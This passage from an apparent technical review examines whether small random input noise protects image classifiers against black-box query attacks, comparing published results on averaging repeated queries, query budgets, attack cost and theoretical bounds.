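| Noise | 73.0% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 53.6% | 31.4% | 10.1% | 61.2% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 74.7% | 3.0% | 34.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
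| Fine-tuning and noise | 71.2% | 42.1% | 56.3% | 60.3% | 34.8% | 14.6% | 76.2% | 70.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 81.5% | 41.6% | 28.9% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial training and noise | 58.2% | 86.4% | 87.0% | 81.0% | 63.2% | 38.6% | 95.3% | 86.5% |

Noise alone protected much better against some attacks than others. On ImageNet, the Bandit attack failed on 53.6% of images, but the Square attack failed on only 10.1%. When the Square attack succeeded, it needed 82 queries on average, compared with 77 on the undefended model. On CIFAR-10, the NES attack failed on just 5.0% of images.

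An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the lowest figure in each row matters more than the average. For noise alone, the lowest figures are 5.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on ImageNet. Multiplying these by clean accuracy gives a robust accuracy of at most about 5% and 7%, respectively. This is far weaker than one would expect from a mean success rate of 10%, although the two studies used different attacks and distance limits.

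Fine-tuning with stronger noise raised the lowest attack failure rate to 37.8% on CIFAR-10, but only to 14.6% on ImageNet. Part of the improvement came from the fine-tuning itself. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning alone made NES fail on 40.7% of images, and adding noise at prediction time raised that to 51.6%. Against Square attack, most of the improvement came from the noise, which raised the failure rate from 6.1% to 37.8%.

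Noise combined with adversarial training had the highest attack failure rate in every column. Qin and colleagues write in their introduction that noise improves the robust accuracy of adversarial training by up to 23.1% against Square attack, which is the difference between failure rates of 73.0% and 49.9%. The failure rates in the table can't include images the model misclassified from the start, because one of them (92.3%) is higher than the model's clean accuracy (87.4%). As a share of all images, robust accuracy rises from about 45% to 64% on CIFAR-10 and from about 10% to 22% on ImageNet.

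Noise worked better as a defence when the attack's perturbation was limited by l2 distance. Qin and colleagues report in their supplement that, under this limit, Square attack failed on 48.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 48.1% of ImageNet images at σ = 0.02. NES failed on 19.4% and 50.9%, respectively.

They also tested decision-based attacks with an l-infinity limit. On ImageNet, σ = 0.02 raised the failure rate of HopSkipJump from 15.0% to 87.9% and that of Sign Flip, a random-search attack, from 10.5% to 86.4%. RayS, which searches for the direction with the closest boundary, was much less affected. Its failure rate rose from 6.7% to 32.6% on ImageNet and from 0% to 21.0% on CIFAR-10. None of these decision-based tests included averaging.

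### Averaging on a budget of 10,000 queries

To isolate the effect of averaging, Qin and colleagues repeated the seven attacks at σ = 0.02 with 1, 5 and 10 repeats. In one version of the test they kept the budget at 10,000 queries, with these failure rates:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, M = 1 | CIFAR-10, M = 10 | ImageNet, M = 1 | ImageNet, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
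| ZO-signSGD | 49.3% | 42.1% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| Bandit | 69.6% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 49.0% |
| Square | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 69.2% |
| SimBA | 65.0% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% |

Averaging lowered the attacks' failure rate in ten of the fourteen cases, without any extra queries. Square attack gained the most in relative terms. Its failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 30.1% to 12.1%, so averaging removed more than half of the protection. The 30.1% may be too high, since the supplement gives 21.5% for what appears to be the same model, noise level and square size. Even from 21.5%, averaging would have removed over 40% of the protection.

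Much of the difference between attacks is due to how many queries they have left for repetition within the 10,000-query limit. Square attack needed only about 65 queries on average against the same CIFAR-10 model without noise, so it could repeat each one ten times and stay far below the limit. NES needed about 1,400 queries on ImageNet without noise, so repeating each one ten times would exceed the limit.

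According to the supplement, NES used 60 queries per step on ImageNet and moved each pixel value by 0.005, so it needed at least ten steps to reach the limit of 0.05. Averaging over ten repeats raised the number of queries per step to 600, so 10,000 queries allowed only 16 steps, compared with 166 without averaging. Qin and colleagues suggest that the loss of steps outweighed the better gradient estimates.

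ECO doesn't fit this pattern. It needed only about 208 queries on the CIFAR-10 model without noise, yet averaging made it worse on both datasets. Qin and colleagues don't discuss this exception.

With an l2 limit, the results were more mixed. Ten repeats reduced the failure rate of NES on CIFAR-10 from 65.6% to 52.3% and that of Bandit on ImageNet from 68.4% to 55.3%. But the failure rate of Square attack rose from 70.8% to 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.2% to 84.5% on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues say that failure rates generally fell as the number of repeats grew, which overlooks these results for Square attack, the most query-efficient attack in the set.

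### Averaging on larger budgets

In the other version of the test, which covered only NES and ZO-signSGD, Qin and colleagues increased the query budget in proportion to the number of repeats, so that averaging did not reduce the number of steps. With ten repeats and 100,000 queries, the failure rate of NES fell from 48.4% to 34.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 69.1% on ImageNet. The failure rate of ZO-signSGD fell from 49.3% to 34.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.5% to 74.0% on ImageNet. Averaging therefore made NES slightly stronger on ImageNet with the larger budget, although it had made the attack slightly weaker with the fixed one.

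The attacker's gains shrank as the number of repeats increased. On CIFAR-10, the failure rate of NES was 36.1% with five repeats, 34.2% with ten and 32.7% with twenty. Qin and colleagues take this as support for their Theorem 2, in which the upper bound on the attacker's error stays above zero however many repeats the attacker uses. But the gains would shrink even without this bound, because random error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of repeats. Going from one repeat to five removes 55% of the original error, and going from five to ten removes only another 13%.

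The probe size in these tests, μ = 0.001, was also a poor choice for the attacker because it was only a twentieth of the noise level. Under the linear approximation, the error relative to the true slope is proportional to σ/(μ√M), so averaging M = 20 repeats reduces it by a factor of 4.5, while a probe ten times as large reduces it by a factor of ten. In the supplement, NES with μ = 0.01, 10,000 queries and no averaging failed on only 6% of CIFAR-10 images, which is consistent with this.

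On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues combined the larger probe with averaging. At μ = 0.01, NES failed on 31.3% of images without averaging and on 22.4% when averaging over fifteen repeats with a proportionally larger budget. ZO-signSGD's failure rate fell from 37.3% to 25.7%. With l2 limits, where the noise was more effective, NES's failure rate fell from 66.9% to 55.1%. Averaging therefore helped the attacker even with the better probe, but substantial protection remained in the l2 tests.

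A comparison in the supplement is harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues tested attacks that repeated each query five times against noise and three other defences on ImageNet, including JPEG compression, and concluded that noise did best. With the repeats, the failure rate of Square attack against noise fell from 20.7% to 12.1%. But the failure rate of NES against JPEG compression also fell, from 20.5% to 11.7%, even though compression is deterministic, so repeating a query should return the same answer. The likely cause is a larger query budget, because one average in this test is 12,682 queries, above the stated maximum of 10,000. Extra queries may therefore also explain part of the fall against noise.

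For the results without averaging, the supplement also gives inconsistent failure rates for NES against noise, 41.3% in this comparison and 31.3% elsewhere, with the same average of 2,143.4 queries. If 31.3% is correct, noise did worse against NES than random resizing and padding, against which NES failed 37.8% of the time.

Byun and colleagues provide the clearest test of averaging with large query budgets. They added averaging to HopSkipJump and ran it on the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.01. They also gave the ordinary version up to 200,000 queries, so the two can be compared at the same number of queries. The results are attack success rates, so higher figures are better for the attacker.

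| Total queries | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | not reported | not reported |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | not reported |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | not reported | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | not reported | not reported | 46.6% |

At 10,000 queries, averaging made the attack less effective. At 50,000 queries, averaging over five repeats and not averaging were effectively tied, with a difference of 0.3 points, or three images out of 1,000. Averaging did better at 100,000 queries and much better at 200,000.

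Raising the ordinary attack's budget from 50,000 to 200,000 queries added only two points to its success rate. With twenty repeats, the success rate rose by 12.6 points between 100,000 and 200,000 queries, so this attack could probably exceed 46.6% with more queries. Even so, 46.6% is only about half of the 89.2% that HopSkipJump reached on the undefended model after 5,000 queries.

Ten repeats had different effects on other attacks. The Boundary Attack succeeded on 32.9% of CIFAR-10 images with 100,000 queries, compared with 20.0% for the ordinary version with 10,000. Byun and colleagues didn't run the ordinary version at 100,000 queries, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from averaging. Sign-OPT and GeoDA didn't improve with the tenfold budget, reaching success rates of 21.9% and 12.2%.

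On ImageNet, SimBA-DCT had a success rate of only 11.2% with ten repeats and 200,000 queries. Bandit-TD's success rate fell to 9.2%, from 16.4% for the ordinary version with a tenth of the budget. Averaging may have removed successes that depended on a single lucky noise draw. Both results favour the defence, but neither test used a larger probe.

### The case that averaging costs too much

Byun and colleagues conclude that the query budget limits averaging. They cite the results at 10,000 queries, where five repeats did worse than none, and at 50,000, where ten repeats did worse than five. Both comparisons are correct, but the results at 100,000 and 200,000 queries suggest the opposite. The conclusion holds for an attacker using HopSkipJump who is limited to about 10,000 queries. Even at that budget, it doesn't hold for Square attack, SignHunter or Bandit in the tests by Qin and colleagues.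 They describe averaging as trading query efficiency for a higher success rate.

In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, Aithal and Li (2021) make a similar argument about noise added to a model's outputs. They calculate that an attacker would need an impractical number of repeated queries to recover the gradient.

Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging would be inaccurate even with unlimited queries. Zero-mean noise on the input doesn't produce zero-mean error in the output, because a neural network is nonlinear. They illustrate this with the function $F(x) = x^T x$, the sum of the squared pixel values. At $x = 0$ the true value is 0, but the average with noise is $d\sigma^2$, which is about 15 for an ImageNet image with $d$ = 150,528 and σ = 0.01.

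However, this example doesn't show that the attacker gets a wrong gradient. At any other point, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(x + \eta)\right] = x^T x + d\sigma^2$$

On average, the noise adds the same constant everywhere, so the averaged function has exactly the same slope as the original. In a real network, this error would vary between images and change the slope somewhat. But the attacker is targeting the noisy model, so they need the slope of the averaged function.

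Byun and colleagues also measured how often noise changed the label of the images HopSkipJump queried. The rate rose from 19% without averaging to 32% with five repeats, 38% with ten and 41% with twenty. They take the lack of a decrease as a sign that averaging doesn't remove the problem. But averaging can only change which images the attacker queries, not how sensitive a given image is to noise, and noise changes labels most often near the decision boundary. The rise therefore probably means that the averaged attack was staying closer to the boundary, as HopSkipJump is supposed to do, which would also fit its higher success rate.

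## The case that noise only raises the attacker's cost

Averaging eventually helped HopSkipJump against small noise, although it took 100,000 queries or more. Critics of random defences would expect this, because they think noise leaves adversarial examples near an image in place and only makes them slower to find.

Their argument starts from the average. When a defence adds noise η to an image $x$, each output is random, but the average output

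$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[ f(x + \eta) \right]$$

is an ordinary, fixed function of the image. *Stochastic Security* (2020) makes this point about random preprocessing in general and concludes that a fair evaluation has to attack $F$. With small noise, $F$ should be close to the undefended classifier, because the defender chose σ so that predictions would barely change. The undefended classifier has adversarial examples near almost every image, so $F$ very probably has them too. An attacker can estimate $F$ as accurately as they like by running the model more often, so the noise costs them extra runs and nothing else. Athalye and colleagues put the conclusion bluntly. If two defences are equally robust, but attacking one takes a second and attacking the other takes ten, the slower one isn't any more robust.

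### Random defences that failed against averaging

The evidence for this view comes mostly from white-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off some of a network's neurons on every run. Its designers had tested only one step along one random gradient. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an l-infinity perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

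Athalye and colleagues also attacked a defence that resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros. Its designers had tried an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and had dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step and averaged the gradients, which reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

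By 2020, most defence designers knew about averaging gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues found that some had left it out or done it badly. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers restarted their attack many times but never averaged gradients within a step. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients per step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. With adversarial training added, ME-Net's accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone.

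Mixup Inference blends each image with other randomly chosen images. The original evaluation averaged the finished perturbations from several attacks that had each failed, and reported an accuracy of about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran the random blending inside the attack and averaged at every step. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defence.

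Averaging can also fail for reasons unrelated to the noise. One detector that Tramèr and colleagues studied adds Gaussian noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores change too much. Its designers tried EOT with little success. Their attack did poorly because it sought the most confident wrong answer possible, and the detector flags unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead tried to match the scores of a real image from another class, and the detector caught only 17% of the resulting images. When they added EOT to this objective, it caught none. A failed EOT attack is therefore weak evidence for a random defence unless the evaluator has also checked the attack's objective.

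### Defences that fail even without averaging

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether averaging had been necessary at all. They reran earlier attacks with one gradient per step, and adjusted only the number and size of the steps. These are their results for four random defences, with the total number of gradients per image in brackets:

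| Defence | Success with averaging | Success without averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 100% (30,000) | 99.0% (1,000) |
| Random resizing and padding | 100% (30,000) | 100% (200) |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 100% (5,000) | 100% (500) |
| Noise-based detector | 100% (4,000) | 96.1% (4,000) |

Their explanation is that an attack with many small steps already averages out the noise. Each step follows a slightly wrong gradient, but the errors point in different directions and largely cancel over hundreds of steps.

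Averaging several gradients per step helped the attacker only when the noise was heavy. On ImageNet classifiers trained for randomized smoothing, ordinary gradient attacks did well at σ = 0.25 if they ran for long enough. At σ = 0.5, a targeted attack using 1,000 gradients succeeded on 40.3% of images when it averaged ten gradients per step, and on 34.8% when it used one gradient per step for 1,000 steps. The small-noise defence uses a σ of 0.01 or 0.02, so it may barely hinder an attacker who has the model's gradients.

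The same noise can be negligible for a white-box attacker but a serious obstacle for a query attacker. A white-box attacker gets the slope for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image from one gradient computation. A query attacker has to infer it by taking small differences between noisy outputs and dividing them by a tiny probe size.

### Training the model to tolerate the noise

Gao and colleagues also argue that random defences undermine themselves. Strong randomness reduces accuracy, so the defender trains the model on randomized images until it classifies them well. They call a model invariant if it predicts the same label for every random draw. But if the randomness no longer affects the predictions, it seems unlikely to stop an attack.

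*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* proves a version of this for a very simple classifier. The input is a single number, centred on 1 for one class and on −1 for the other, with standard deviation 1. The best classifier checks whether the number is positive. The attacker can move it by up to 1. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The defender then recovers accuracy by moving the decision boundary from 0 to 1, and then by taking a majority vote over many draws of the noise. The paper's appendix gives the figures in the first two columns below, and the last column is their product.

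| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Still correct under attack, among inputs correct before it | Correct under attack, among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Boundary moved | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote added | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column. On that measure, noise improves robustness, but each step that restores accuracy reduces that improvement. Their Theorem 1 proves that this always happens in their setting.

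The last column is stronger evidence against the defence than the theorem is, because robust accuracy as a share of all inputs never changes. The noise made the classifier wrong about more inputs before the attack, which left fewer correct predictions for the attacker to overturn. This fits Gao and colleagues' comment that the apparent robustness of such defences comes from the errors they introduce. But it also means that the noise gave no real protection in this example for retraining to remove.

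The example is also a poor model of small Gaussian noise under a query attack. Small noise has a mean of zero, so in this setting the boundary would already be in the best place and retraining would do nothing. The example has only one dimension, so the attacker always knows which way to push, whereas a query attacker's main difficulty is finding the right direction among thousands.

Gao and colleagues ran experiments that are closer to practice. They tested a classifier for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with added Gaussian noise of σ between 0.1 and 0.5, before and after fine-tuning it on noisy images. At σ = 0.3 and above, targeted attacks almost never worked before fine-tuning, and worked much more often afterwards. The attack took 200 steps without averaging, so it may have been too weak for the original model under such heavy noise. If so, some of the protection that fine-tuning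 removed was never robust, which would do little to strengthen the case for the defence.

Qin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since query attacks failed more often after they fine-tuned their models. But they also raised σ from 0.02 to 0.05, whereas Gao and colleagues compared models at the same σ.

Invariance also helps a query attacker less than the argument suggests. Byun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was nearly invariant to the noise at σ = 0.01 without extra training, yet query attacks still failed on most images because the scores varied, as did the labels near the decision boundary. Invariance on ordinary images therefore weakens the defence mainly when the attacker has gradients.

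### The price of a reliable comparison

How much averaging costs a query attacker depends on how large the noise is compared with the change they want to detect. Suppose each reading of the loss has a standard deviation $s$, and a trial change to the image really lowers the loss by Δ. If the attacker averages $M$ readings before the change and $M$ after it, the difference has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/M}$. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the attacker gets the sign wrong with probability

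$$w = \Phi\left( -\frac{\Delta}{s} \sqrt{\frac{M}{2}} \right)$$

Byun and colleagues measured $s$ = 0.04 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.01. For a true change of 0.02, the sign is wrong 36% of the time with one query on each side, 13% with ten and 4% with 25. Each comparison takes $2M$ queries, so these error rates require 2, 20 and 50 queries.

Whether the extra accuracy is worth buying depends on how often a trial change helps. Imagine an attacker who keeps every change that seems to lower the loss, where a share $p$ of the changes lower it by 0.02 and the rest raise it by 0.02. For each comparison, the attacker keeps $p(1-w)$ helpful changes and $(1-p)w$ harmful ones, so the net gain is simply $p - w$. With 10,000 queries, that comes to:

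| Repeats (M) | Wrong sign | Comparisons | Net gain if half of changes help | Net gain if one in ten helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 5,000 | 691 | −1,309 |
| 10 | 13% | 500 | 184 | −16 |
| 25 | 4% | 200 | 92 | 12 |

When half of the changes help, the attacker does best without averaging. More than a third of the decisions are then wrong, but the attacker makes so many that the correct ones easily outweigh them. When only one change in ten helps, an attack without averaging ends up further from its goal than it started, and a larger budget widens the gap. Averaging over 25 repeats lets the attack progress slowly, and a larger budget then helps.

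Real attacks are less uniform than this, since the changes vary in size and the noise varies between images. Although HopSkipJump uses labels instead of scores, its results against small noise follow a similar pattern, in that averaging helps only when the query budget is large.

The number of repeats needed for a given error rate is proportional to $(s/\Delta)^2$, so it rises quickly as the changes get smaller. For a true change of 0.005, an error rate of 13% takes 160 repeats, or 320 queries per comparison, so 10,000 queries allow only 31 comparisons. For a true change of 0.1, a single query on each side gives an error rate of 4%. The critics are right that averaging can overcome the noise, but the extra queries needed range from none to far more than an attacker can make.

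### Whether the average is the wrong target

One reply is Byun and colleagues' point that the average output of a nonlinear model differs from its clean output. Besides the sum of squares, they give the example of a ReLU, a common network component that returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With Gaussian noise on an input $x$, the average output of a simple ReLU is

$$x \, \Phi\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma \, \phi\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)$$

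where φ is the standard Gaussian density. At $x = 0$, the clean output is 0 and the average is about 0.4σ, or 0.004 at σ = 0.01. So the two do differ, as Byun and colleagues say. But the gap shrinks quickly away from zero, and at $x$ = 0.03 it is less than 0.00001.

The slope matters more to an attacker. The slope of a clean ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The slope of the average is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Averaging thus gives the attacker a smoother function than the clean model, and smoother functions are generally easier to optimise.

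The attacker has to fool the noisy model rather than the clean one, and Qin and colleagues treat the noise-averaged loss as the attacker's objective. They note that this loss differs from the clean loss by at most $K\sigma\sqrt{d}$, with $K$ and $d$ as in their Theorem 1. A larger gap would require more noise, which would reduce the model's accuracy.

The reply is partly right near the decision boundary. If an image's average margin is only just below zero, many single draws will still give the right label, so an attacker who stops there has an unreliable adversarial example. *Stochastic Security* therefore recommends that attackers average over enough runs before they declare success, and notes that evaluations typically used only about 10 to 30. The attacker must then push the image further past the boundary, but the average margin is still the right quantity to optimise.

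### The error left over in Theorem 2

Qin and colleagues offer a more technical reply. Their Theorem 2 covers an attacker who estimates the gradient from $M$ repeated pairs of queries, and it assumes that the slope of the loss, like the loss itself, can't change too fast. Let $K_1$ be the limit on how fast the slope changes and ε the l2 limit on the perturbation. For an attack with $N$ steps of constant size $h$, the average squared length of the gradient is at most

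$$\frac{K \epsilon}{N h} + h B_M$$

where

$$B_M = K^2 K_1 d^2 \left( \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{\mu^2 M} \right) + \frac{\sigma^2 K K_1^2 d^{5/2}}{\mu} + \frac{\sigma^4 K_1^3 d^3 (M+1)}{2 \mu^2 M}$$

More repeats shrink the part of $B_M$ that has $M$ only in the denominator. But as $M$ goes to infinity, $(M+1)/M$ approaches 1, so the last term approaches $\sigma^4 K_1^3 d^3 / 2\mu^2$ rather than zero. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging can improve an attack only to a limited extent, especially when $\sigma$ is large compared with the probe size $\mu$.

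This is an upper bound, like their Theorem 1, so a leftover term in it doesn't prove that the attack has any leftover error. Even if the bound were exact, the attacker could get around it, because all of $B_M$ is multiplied by the step size $h$. Taking four times as many steps, each half as long, halves both parts of the bound, and the attacker can repeat this until the bound is as small as they like. On this reading of the theorem, the noise only adds steps to the attack, which is what the critics had already said.

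The leftover noise terms also seem to come from the method of proof. With infinitely many repeats, the defender's noise averages out, and the attacker compares exact values of the averaged loss. That loss is a fixed function with the same limits $K$ and $K_1$ as the original, because averaging can't make a function steeper or more sharply curved. The attacker therefore faces only the ordinary difficulty of a query attack on a smooth function without noise. Applying Theorem 2 to the averaged loss with σ set to zero gives $B = K^2 K_1 d^2 / 2$, which has no noise terms.

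Neither reply shows that any of the protection survives unlimited averaging. The stronger argument for small noise is that real attackers can't make unlimited queries.

### When cost is a form of protection

The critics partly accept this. Gao and colleagues say that random preprocessing does make attacks harder in "a low-query setting", where the attacker can't find examples that reliably cross a noisy boundary. Tramèr and colleagues remark that score-based and decision-based attacks do poorly against random defences, but they mean this as a warning to evaluators. If these attacks struggle with almost any randomness, stopping them is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

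Athalye and colleagues are stricter, and say it isn't meaningful to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand iterations. That is persuasive for a white-box attacker, who can run the model overnight on their own hardware. But queries pass through the defender's system, so the defender can charge for them, cap them or look for suspicious patterns, and an attacker who sends the same image 25 times is easier to spot. Athalye and colleagues also list query access among the things a threat model should specify.

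The protection is then worth as much as the extra queries cost. At $2,400 per million queries, the price Ilyas and colleagues reported for one commercial service, a 10,000-query attack costs $24 per image. Repeating every query 25 times raises that to $600. This might deter someone who wants to get thousands of images past a content filter, but probably not someone who needs only one. An experiment's cap of 10,000 queries also reflects real protection only if the service itself enforces a cap, even on attackers who spread their queries over many accounts.

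Gao and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to work out what the random preprocessing does and compute its average locally, instead of querying the defence repeatedly. Gaussian noise is about the easiest kind to imitate because the attacker only has to learn σ. The attacker would still need the defended model, or a close enough substitute, to run the noisy inputs through.

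## What later studies found when attackers averaged over the noise

Later studies used the Square attack for most of their averaging tests because it needs few enough queries to make repeating them practical. It overcame most of the protection that input noise gave ordinarily trained classifiers. Slower attacks gained less from averaging, and some did worse. Several groups have also moved the randomness into the hidden layers or the output scores, which seems mainly to raise the number of repeats an attacker needs.

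### Ten repeats on a budget of 10,000 queries

Nguyen and colleagues tested averaging on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two networks, VGG19 and ResNet50. They compared noise on the input with noise in the hidden layers, which they call feature noise, and set both so that they reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount (1.4 percentage points on VGG19).

The next table gives robust accuracy for VGG19, so higher figures are better for the defender. The attacks on the noisy versions had 10,000 queries per image. The last column gives the undefended network's accuracy after only 1,000 queries.

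| Attack | Input noise, M = 1 | Input noise, M = 10 | Feature noise, M = 1 | Feature noise, M = 10 | No defence, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 27.1% | 3.2% | 58.4% | 23.1% | 0.6% |
| SignHunter | 21.8% | 7.6% | 42.4% | 17.0% | 3.2% |
| NES | 58.0% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 86.0% | 68.8% |

Averaging made Square attack and SignHunter much stronger without extra queries. Repeating each query ten times means 10,000 queries cover 1,000 different inputs, so the last column shows roughly what each attack would achieve if averaging removed all the noise. Square attack came within three points of that result against input noise.

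Against input noise, the SignHunter attack gained little from extra queries unless it used them for averaging. Raising its budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries lowered robust accuracy only from 22.7% to 21.8%. Using the same extra queries to repeat measurements and average the results lowered it to 7.6%.

The NES result is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Averaging raised robust accuracy from 58.0% to 78.8%, but most of that 78.8% is due to the attack running out of steps. With only 1,000 queries, NES left robust accuracy at 68.8% even on the undefended network, so the noise accounts for only about ten points. With 10,000 queries, NES reduced that figure to 16.6%. An attacker with ten repeats and 100,000 queries could therefore probably get well below 78.8%, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this.

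The results for ResNet50 were similar. With ten repeats and 10,000 queries, robust accuracy was 13.3% under Square attack, 9.4% under SignHunter and 90.7% under NES. Without averaging, robust accuracy under Square attack was 48.8% at a slightly lower noise level and 54.8% at a higher one. An evaluator using Square attack would conclude that averaging removes most of the defence's benefit, but this loss would be missed if NES were the only attack tested. Since attackers can choose which attack to use, the defence should be judged on the Square attack and SignHunter results.

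Averaging helped Square attack even on a budget of 1,000 queries. On ResNet50 with input noise, robust accuracy fell from 52.9% without averaging to 42.0% with five repeats and 35.0% with ten, although ten repeats left the attack only 100 different inputs to try. At the same budget, SignHunter did best with five repeats, which lowered robust accuracy to 17.6%, compared with 29.9% without averaging and 21.1% with ten repeats.

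These results agree with Qin and colleagues' finding that averaging helped Square attack and SignHunter on CIFAR-10 at a fixed query budget. They don't support the view that averaging uses too many queries to be practical for an attacker limited to 10,000.

### How much of the gain comes from extra queries

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) tested a wider range of repeats in *Random Logit Scaling*. They ran Square attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an l-infinity limit of 0.05, using 2,000 images for up to ten repeats and 1,000 images for 25 or more.

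They compared input noise with feature noise, with the output noise that Aithal and Li proposed, and with their own defence, logit scaling, which multiplies the class scores by a random number. The table gives attack success rates, so higher figures are better for the attacker.

| Defence | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 25 | M = 50 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, σ = 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
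| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 84.9% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| Output noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |

At σ = 0.01, ten repeats appear to raise the success rate by 26 points, but Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps in each of the first three columns, so the attack had up to 1,000 queries without averaging and up to 10,000 with ten repeats. Isolating the effect of averaging requires comparing the ten-repeat results with an attack without averaging that also had 10,000 queries.

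Dashtbani and colleagues report two sets of results for that ordinary attack. They don't name the attack or network for the second set, but its figures are close to those of the first, so both sets probably use the same attack and network.

| Defence | M = 1, first set | M = 1, second set | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, σ = 0.01 | 89.8% | 86.4% | 82.7% |
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | 79.0% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
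| Feature noise | 70.9% | 69.0% | 71.6% |
| Output noise | 66.2% | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 56.4% | 55.5% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 46.2% | 42.5% |

With the same number of queries, averaging over ten repeats made little difference. It did four to seven points worse than the ordinary attack against input noise at σ = 0.01, and one to four points better against feature and output noise. Most of the apparent gain from ten repeats therefore came from the extra queries.

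The starting figure of 56.8% is also doubtful. Elsewhere, Dashtbani and colleagues give 76.1% for the same noise level and 1,000 queries without averaging. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, found 80.5% in a very similar test. The two papers share an author. If either figure is right, the extra queries and the averaging together added only two to seven points.

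It isn't clear why ten repeats helped Square attack so much on Nguyen and colleagues' networks and so little on this one. One difference is that the ordinary attack didn't stall here. At σ = 0.01, its success rate rose from 76.1% at 1,000 queries to 86.4% at 10,000. Some of those later successes may be due to lucky noise draws, since trying 10,000 different inputs gives the attack more chances to get lucky than trying 1,000 averaged inputs.

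### The query limit for 25 to 100 repeats

With 25 repeats, Square attack succeeded on 97.0% of images at σ = 0.01 and 94.9% at σ = 0.02. How bad this is for the defence depends on the number of queries. Dashtbani and colleagues don't give a limit for this test, though they say they used a budget of 10,000 queries in all their evaluations. If they kept the 1,000-step limit from the tests with fewer repeats, 25 repeats would allow 25,000 queries and 100 repeats 100,000. In an appendix they equate 10,000 queries at 100 repeats with 500 steps, but the correct number is 100 steps; 500 steps would fit 20 repeats.

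A total limit of 10,000 queries, counting repeats, fits the results best. At σ = 0.01, the success rate fell from 97.0% with 25 repeats to 83.7% with 100. With the same number of steps, more averaging should have helped the attacker or made no difference. Under the fixed limit, though, the attack would have had 400 steps with 25 repeats and only 100 steps with 100 repeats. Square attack took 115 queries on average to fool the undefended network, so 100 steps would be too few for many images even without noise.

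The results at 100 repeats support the same conclusion. The success rates against both levels of input noise, feature noise and output noise were all between 83.7% and 84.9%, although they had differed by up to 12 points at 25 repeats. Most likely, 100 repeats averaged away nearly all the noise in each case, and the remaining failures came from using too few steps.

If the limit was 10,000, then 25 repeats clearly beat an ordinary attack with the same limit, with a success rate of 94.9% at σ = 0.02, compared with 74% to 79% without averaging. However, the jump from ten repeats to 25 is suspiciously large, since the attack would have had fewer than half as many steps with 25. The two tests used different numbers of images, and the first test's setup may have differed in other ways too, given its low starting figure.

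The attack was cheap. At σ = 0.01 and 25 repeats, successful attacks used an average of 1,264 queries, which would cost about $3 per image at the price Ilyas and colleagues reported.

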